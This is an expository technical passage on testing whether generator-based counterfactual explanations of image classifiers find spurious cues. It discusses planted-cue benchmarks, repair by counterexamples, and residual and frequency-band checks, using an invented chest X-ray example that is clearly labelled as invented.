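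The same disagreement exists about methods that divide a prediction among its input features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. Suppose a model's score is twice the value for blond hair and doesn't depend on makeup, but the two features always have the same value in the data. If the average value of each feature is 0, a person with a value of 1 for both gets a score of 2. A method that is true to the model changes each feature separately, so it attributes 2 to hair and 0 to makeup. A method that is true to the data accounts for the two features always occurring together, so it attributes 1 to each.

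The first answer is right for someone who wants to know what the model computes, and the second for someone who wants to know which features carry information about its score. A traversal in which hair and makeup change together gives something like the second answer.

For images, the choice depends on who is asking:

- A patient or doctor may ask which realistic change would lead to a different diagnosis. A traversal can answer this well if the generator can draw the relevant changes.
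- A developer may ask which patterns the classifier responds to, including faint ones. This requires tests outside the generator's range, and the answer may be impossible to present as a natural-looking picture.
- A security team may ask how small a deliberate change could cause an error. A pixel search can find such changes, and their realism matters only if the attacker has to hide them.

The case for realism is strongest when the generator's images match what the classifier will receive. Images can look natural without matching those inputs, though researchers sometimes assume otherwise. In Zhang and colleagues' study, removing the finest detail from natural photographs changed many of the classifier's decisions. A generator that smooths this detail away doesn't represent the inputs the classifier will receive, so its traversals can fall short even for people who care only about realistic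 images.

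## Testing whether a traversal finds the cues a classifier uses

Nobody knows for certain which cues most classifiers use, so there is usually nothing to check a traversal's result against. Researchers solve this problem by planting a cue. They tie an irrelevant feature to the label in the training data, for example by adding a mark to the corner of most smiling faces, and confirm that the classifier has learned to use it. If an explanation method works, changing the mark should flip the classifier's decision in some of the images it produces.

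### Planted cues and how to measure success

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, planted cues in three sets of images:

- **Faces.** The classifier had to recognize smiles, but a copyright tag in the bottom right corner also predicted the label.
- **Square.** Each image shows a small square on a plain background. The classifier had to judge the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the much larger background also predicted the label.
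- **Tissue.** The classifier had to recognize cancer in microscope images from a collection called Camelyon17. All the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, and the two hospitals' images differ in colour.

The Square images are especially useful because researchers can fully determine which cues the classifier uses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, drew squares for a whole grid of foreground and background brightnesses and scored each image with the classifier, which amounts to a traversal with a perfect generator. In one version of their training data, the background predicted the label for 98 percent of the images. The boundary they plotted for this version depends almost entirely on the background. The classifier correctly labeled every training image but only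 51.1 percent of test images in which background and label were unrelated.

Bender and colleagues measured three things for each explanation method:

- The flip rate is the share of images whose decision the method managed to change.
- The transfer rate is the share of those flips that also change the decision of a second network. They trained this network to imitate the original from a different random starting point, so a change that exploits an accident of one network's weights should not work on both.
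- The repair gain is the percentage of the classifier's errors that disappear after retraining with the altered images. If accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent, half the errors are gone and the gain is 50.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the repair in detail:

1. The explanation method alters an image until the classifier's decision flips.
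2. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed. The teacher can be a person, or a network trained on data without the planted cue.
3. If the true class is the same, the altered image joins the training data under its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged data and takes a test in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

Suppose a method flips a decision by brightening the background. The square has not changed, so the teacher keeps the old label, and the classifier learns to ignore the background. If the method misses the background, the classifier learns little about it from the new images.

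Two control experiments support this reading. When the teacher answered at random, the repaired classifier did no better than guessing. Adding images from the same diffusion model without using the classifier to guide the changes raised accuracy on Square only from 51.1 to 54.9 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for the guided repair.

### What four methods found

Bender and colleagues compared ACE, DiME, FastDiME and their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). All four use diffusion models rather than GANs or VAEs. SCE takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier and passes them through the diffusion model. It also restores the original pixels in regions that don't need to change, and prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in the previous one.

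| Planted cue | Method | Decisions flipped | Flips that transferred | Repair gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8 |
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0 |
| Copyright tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3 |
| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6 |
| Background of square | ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 0.0 |
| Background of square | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3 |
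| Background of square | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3 |
| Background of square | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4 |
| Hospital | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0 |
| Hospital | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8 |
| Hospital | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3 |
| Hospital | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0 |

A high flip rate is evidently weak evidence that a method has found the cue. DiME flipped 93 percent of the tissue decisions, but repairing the classifier with DiME's images made it slightly worse.

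The Square results illustrate the opposite mistake. Changing the background is enough to flip this classifier's decisions, but ACE flipped only 3.4 percent of them, so a researcher who relied on ACE might wrongly conclude that hardly any realistic change affects the classifier. SCE flipped every decision using the same type of diffusion model, so ACE's low rate was probably due to its search rather than the generator.

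The results also depend on the classifier. When Bender and colleagues repeated the copyright-tag experiment with a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-18, SCE's gain fell from 69.6 to 30.9.

### Evidence in favour of restricting the search

Bender and colleagues then removed one part of SCE at a time and repeated the Square experiment.

| Part removed | Decisions flipped | Flips that transferred | Repair gain |
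|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4 |
| Generative model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8 |
| Smoothed classifier | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Preference for small changes | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7 |
| Variety between counterfactuals | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9 |

Without the generative model, only about 20 percent of all images had a flip that transferred (41.4 percent of 48.5 percent), compared with 96 percent for the full method. The search found changes that flipped one network's output but explained little. This is good evidence for restricting a search to images a generative model can produce, at least when the model can generate the cue.

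That condition held here. The background is the largest thing in the picture and has a single brightness, so it is a very easy cue to draw. In their repair experiments, Delzer and Bender trained the diffusion model on the same images as the classifier, cue included. Experiments like these can measure how much restriction helps, but not how much harm it does when the generator leaves the cue out. To measure that harm, one could train the classifier on faces with tags and the generator on faces without them. No path through the generator's codes should then reveal the tag, however strongly the classifier relies on it.

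The three measures apply directly to GANs and VAEs because they require only images and classifier scores. The reason for the benefit also applies to GANs, which, like diffusion models, suppress parts of the classifier's gradient that lead away from realistic images. The percentages do not transfer, because SCE starts from the photograph and restores many of its pixels, whereas a GAN has to redraw the whole image from a short latent code and may lose a small tag before the search begins.

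Removing the smoothed classifier hurt the results even more than removing the generative model. An ordinary traversal that follows the classifier's raw gradient may therefore miss a cue that its generator can draw. However, Bender and colleagues trained the smoothed copy partly on adversarial examples. Such training makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns, so the copy may guide the search away from a faint cue that the original classifier uses.

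### Checking that the intended feature changed

Some methods predict from the latent code whether the classifier's decision will flip, without generating the image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many of these predictions are correct. Its method, DiDAE, uses a diffusion-type decoder instead of a GAN or VAE.

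DiDAE first turns an image into a list of numbers using an existing network such as CLIP. A dictionary supplies thousands of directions in this representation, many of which correspond to a recognizable feature. To test a direction, DiDAE moves the image along it as far as the most extreme value found in a validation set. A simple linear formula that imitates the classifier predicts whether this should change the decision. A predicted change counts as a latent flip, and two checks follow:

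1. The decoder draws the edited image, and the real classifier scores it. If the decision changes, the latent flip has become a decoded flip.
2. The encoder converts the new image back into numbers. If the intended feature moved in the requested direction, the flip is verified.

Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. They planted a water-jet cue by keeping only training photographs of fireboats spraying a jet and lifeboats without one. The water-jet direction produced 444 latent flips, of which 109 survived decoding and 92 passed both checks. Another direction, which software had labelled "hertfordshire", produced 309 latent flips, but only 4 passed both checks. It would have ranked second among all the directions by latent flips alone.

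Repairing the classifier along the directions judged irrelevant raised its accuracy from 93.4 to 98.1 percent on images without a jet, and from 98.8 to 99.3 percent on images with one. The gain was larger on images without a jet, where relying on the jet as a cue would have caused errors. This supports the diagnosis that the classifier had relied on it.

The experiment favoured the method because Bender and colleagues used the dictionary's water-jet direction to select the training photographs. They say that recovering that direction checks the ranking and is not a discovery. A cue with no direction in the dictionary would not have reached the first check.

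A latent traversal as defined here already scores the decoded images, so it never counts latent flips. It usually lacks the second check, which confirms that the intended feature changed. A VAE's encoder can provide this check, while an ordinary GAN needs a separately trained encoder or another program that measures the feature. Even with the check, other features may have changed too. In another experiment, moving along a direction labelled "tracks" often changed the whole scene to a view along the rails with no train, which the classifier labelled "freight car".

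Bender and colleagues also acknowledge that DiDAE depends on the quality of its dictionary and generator. Verification can remove false findings, but any feature the decoder doesn't produce will still be missing from the list.

### How far to trust the measures

The 2026 study warns that a pattern too faint to see could raise both flip and transfer rates. If it fooled every classifier trained on the same data, it would change the decisions of both the original classifier and its copy. It could also score well on measures of whether an edit changes only one feature, if it fooled the network that measures the features. This concern is realistic because the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues showed that one network can learn faint cues from images altered to fool another.

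The problem appears in results on celebrity faces, where the classifier had to recognize blond hair and the person's sex was the misleading cue. SCE produced a transferable flip for 96.5 percent of the images, and DiDAE did so for 58.9 percent. But SCE's repair gain was 23.4, compared with 35.5 for DiDAE. In a random sample of sixteen faces, SCE often flipped the prediction with masks and textures that do not belong on a face. Looking at a random sample, including the failures, is an easy precaution for any traversal study.

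Bender and colleagues trust the repair gain most because it depends on accuracy on real images, and they argue that a classifier learns nothing from a meaningless edit. This claim is probably too strong, because adding imperceptibly altered images to the training set under their original labels is a form of adversarial training, which can change which cues a classifier uses.

The gain also varies a lot between studies. The following table compares results on Square, including those from an earlier version of DiDAE's evaluation in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026). The second column shows gains calculated from the accuracies in the study of the repair method.

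| Method | Bender and colleagues, June 2025 | Bender and colleagues, October 2025 | Bender and Morik, January 2026 | Bender and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 8.8 | 66.3 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.6 |

SCE's gain is stable, but FastDiME's ranges from below zero to about 76. The October 2026 figures are averages over four runs, and ACE's standard deviation was 38.8, as large as its mean. In the same experiment, DiME's gain was 69.1 although only 8 percent of the images had a flip that transferred. Bender and colleagues note that a few reasonable images can be enough to repair a classifier on simple data. A high gain therefore shows that some of the images were informative, but a low gain from a single run is weak evidence that a method missed the cue.

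A classifier can also use a cue even when changing that cue alone doesn't flip its decision. The blond-hair classifier used both hair colour and sex. When DiDAE changed only one of them, the other was still evidence for the original class, and the decision flipped only about half the time. This is a good reason to record changes in the logit as well as flips during a traversal.

Delzer and Bender compared the repair method with four others in nine settings drawn from five sets of images. They trained most of the classifiers on only 800 images, with as few as eight examples of each rare combination of label and cue. The repair based on SCE's counterfactuals had the highest accuracy, averaged over the combinations, in six settings and the second highest in two. On Square, it raised accuracy from 51.1 to 94.5 percent in one version and from 68.1 to 91.5 percent in the other. The repair did not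 need the correct labels for the planted cue that the competing methods had, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data.

The repair method failed in one of the two tissue settings, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent and accuracy for the worst combination fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. The study is not fully independent, since Bender helped develop both the repair method and SCE.

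Another difficulty is that a traversal may be right when it finds a cue other than the planted one, because images can contain unplanted features that happen to be linked to the labels. Delzer and Bender found two such features while testing software that groups images by their heat maps. The software sorted some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and some faces by the colour of the background.

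### An invented case for testing an ordinary traversal

Most researchers who run a traversal have no planted cue, but they do have the original photograph, which still contains everything the generator left out. Four tests use that photograph.

The case that follows is invented, including all its numbers. It resembles a real one that Delzer and Bender mention, in which a pneumonia classifier relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Suppose the logit for "pneumonia" is

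2C + 3M + 1.5T − 3,

where C is the cloudiness of the lungs, M is the visibility of a metal letter that staff at one hospital place in the corner, and T is the strength of the fine grain. A photograph with C = 0.5, M = 1 and T = 1 scores 2.5, so the classifier labels it "pneumonia".

The researcher's GAN reproduces the cloudiness but omits the letter and most of the grain, so M = 0 and T = 0.2. Along a traversal that changes only the cloudiness, the logit is 2C − 2.7, so the decision flips at C = 1.35. The researcher concludes that this classifier diagnoses pneumonia only when the lungs are very cloudy.

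### Test 1: compare the photograph with its reconstruction

The first test is to compare the classifier's scores for the photograph x and its reconstruction g(z₀), where z₀ is the traversal's starting code. In the invented case, the scores are 2.5 and −1.7. The gap of 4.2 shows that the generator has lost or added something that matters to the classifier, but it doesn't show what that is.

Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) ran this test on PRISM, a diffusion model rather than a GAN or VAE. They report that a classifier's logits hardly changed between original chest X-rays and PRISM's reconstructions of them, and conclude that the reconstructions keep the details needed for classification. This is reasonable, especially as the logits for several classes agreed, but equal scores can also result from two errors that cancel. In the invented case, if the GAN omitted the letter and drew the grain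 at three times its actual strength, the reconstruction would score 1 + 0 + 4.5 − 3 = 2.5, the same as the photograph.

The test can reveal a missing cue only if some of the photographs contain it, so the researcher should include photographs from every class and every source. For example, an X-ray from a hospital that doesn't use the letter would show a gap of only 1.2, caused by the grain.

### Test 2: add the residual back and repeat the path

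The residual is the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, r = x − g(z₀). The researcher adds it to every image on the path and scores the results, so the classifier now computes

f(g(z) + r).

At the starting code, this image is exactly the photograph. In the invented example, the residual restores the letter and the missing grain, and the logit becomes 2C + 1.5. This is positive at every possible level of cloudiness, so the classifier would still diagnose "pneumonia" if the lungs were perfectly clear. The original traversal's conclusion was therefore wrong for this photograph.

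This test follows from the geometry of the generator's range. Suppose the researcher found z₀ by minimizing the squared pixel distance ‖x − g(z)‖². At a minimum, the gradient of this distance is zero, which means

Jᵀ(x − g(z₀)) = Jᵀr = 0,

where J is the generator's Jacobian at z₀. The residual is therefore perpendicular to the generator's range, in precisely the kind of direction that drops out of the restricted classifier's gradient. A code from an encoder, or from a search that uses another measure of distance, satisfies this only approximately.

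In the three-pixel example, the closest reconstruction of a photograph with pixel values (0, 0, 0.2) is (0, 0, 0). Adding the residual distinguishes the three classifiers that no traversal could tell apart, because their scores become x₁ + 1, x₁ − 1 and x₁ − 201.

Adding the residual gradually can also help. In the invented case, the score of g(z₀) + sr is −1.7 + 4.2s, so restoring about 40 percent of what the generator lost (s ≈ 0.40) flips the diagnosis, although nothing in the lungs has changed.

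The main weakness is that the residual stays in place while the rest of the image changes. If a path turns a head, the original edges of the face remain as a faint ghost, which the classifier may respond to. The work of Zhang and colleagues on natural photographs suggests another problem, because fine detail affected decisions mainly when combined with its original coarse content. The test is therefore most reliable for small changes that do not alter the omitted features. It also keeps the letter fixed, so it can show that the omitted content moves the boundary but not how the classifier would respond to a different letter.

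Several published methods preserve the photograph in related ways. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) and *CounteRGAN* (2020) both train a GAN to produce a change that is added to the original image. Diffusion models offer another option. According to Bender and colleagues' 2026 study, a common way of finding a photograph's code smooths the image and loses high-frequency content. Another way also stores the noise needed at each step of the reconstruction, so replaying the steps recovers the photograph exactly. The traversal then starts from the right image, but its path may still be unable to change every cue in the photograph.

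### Test 3: swap frequency bands

Either lost grain or a missing letter could explain the gap between the two scores. To narrow down the cause, the researcher splits the photograph and its reconstruction into coarse, middle and fine frequency bands with a Fourier transform, then replaces one band of the reconstruction with the same band from the photograph. The classifier then scores this hybrid image.

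In the invented case, the coarse band restores 10 percent of the letter's visibility, the middle band 70 percent and the fine band 20 percent, and all the grain is in the fine band. The table gives the scores for the GAN that loses grain and for the alternative GAN that draws it three times too strong.

| Band taken from the photograph | GAN with too little grain | GAN with too much grain |
|---|---|---|
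| None | −1.7 | 2.5 |
| Coarse | −1.4 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Fine | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For the first GAN, the middle band accounts for half of the gap, so lost grain cannot explain all of it. For the second GAN, Test 1 showed no difference, but swapping single bands changes the score by as much as 2.4, so errors had cancelled each other in Test 1.

The fine band still contains both the grain and the sharp edges of the letter, but adding back only one region of the residual can separate them. Restoring just the corner raises the first reconstruction's score from −1.7 to 1.3, which flips the decision, while restoring everything else raises it only to −0.5, which isn't enough to flip it. The corner is therefore decisive for this photograph, unless the classifier is responding to a visible seam around the pasted region. Covering the letter in other photographs from the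 same hospital would be a good way to check.

Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have published the components of this test. Both groups split photographs into coarse and fine parts and scored the results. The geometry also allows the swap to compare a photograph with its own reconstruction, because the changes in the separate bands add up to the residual. The changes in score add up only if the classifier responds to each band independently, so it is worth also making the swap in the other direction, by putting one band of the reconstruction into the photograph. If the two directions give different results, the bands interact.

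### Test 4: repeat the traversal with a second generator

A second generator can usually produce a different range of images, and its traversals cross the decision boundary in different places. Suppose the researcher trains another GAN only on X-rays from the hospital that uses the letter, and this GAN draws the letter but still loses most of the grain. The logit along the cloudiness path is then 2C + 0.3, so the decision never flips to "healthy". With the first GAN, the decision flipped at C = 1.35, so the result depends on the generator.

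If the second GAN can also fade the letter out, the researcher can hold the cloudiness at 0.5 and change only M, the letter's visibility. The logit is then 3M − 1.7, and the decision flips when M falls below about 0.57. This is direct evidence that the letter affects the classifier in generated images. If the cloudiness changed along with the letter, the researcher would need more paths to separate their effects, as with blond hair and makeup.

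Agreement between generators is much less informative. A second GAN trained on the same images in the same way might also omit the letter, in which case its traversal would again flip at C = 1.35. The comparison is more useful if the second generator has a different design, different training data or a training objective that includes the classifier.

The StylEx ablation is a published example of this test, since changing the generator raised the share of flipped retinal decisions from 0 to 100 percent. The repair study by Bender and colleagues is related, but it changed the search method, and accuracy on Square after the repair ranged from 51.1 to 94.5 percent. A researcher who changes the generator should therefore keep the search the same, because otherwise either change could explain a different result.
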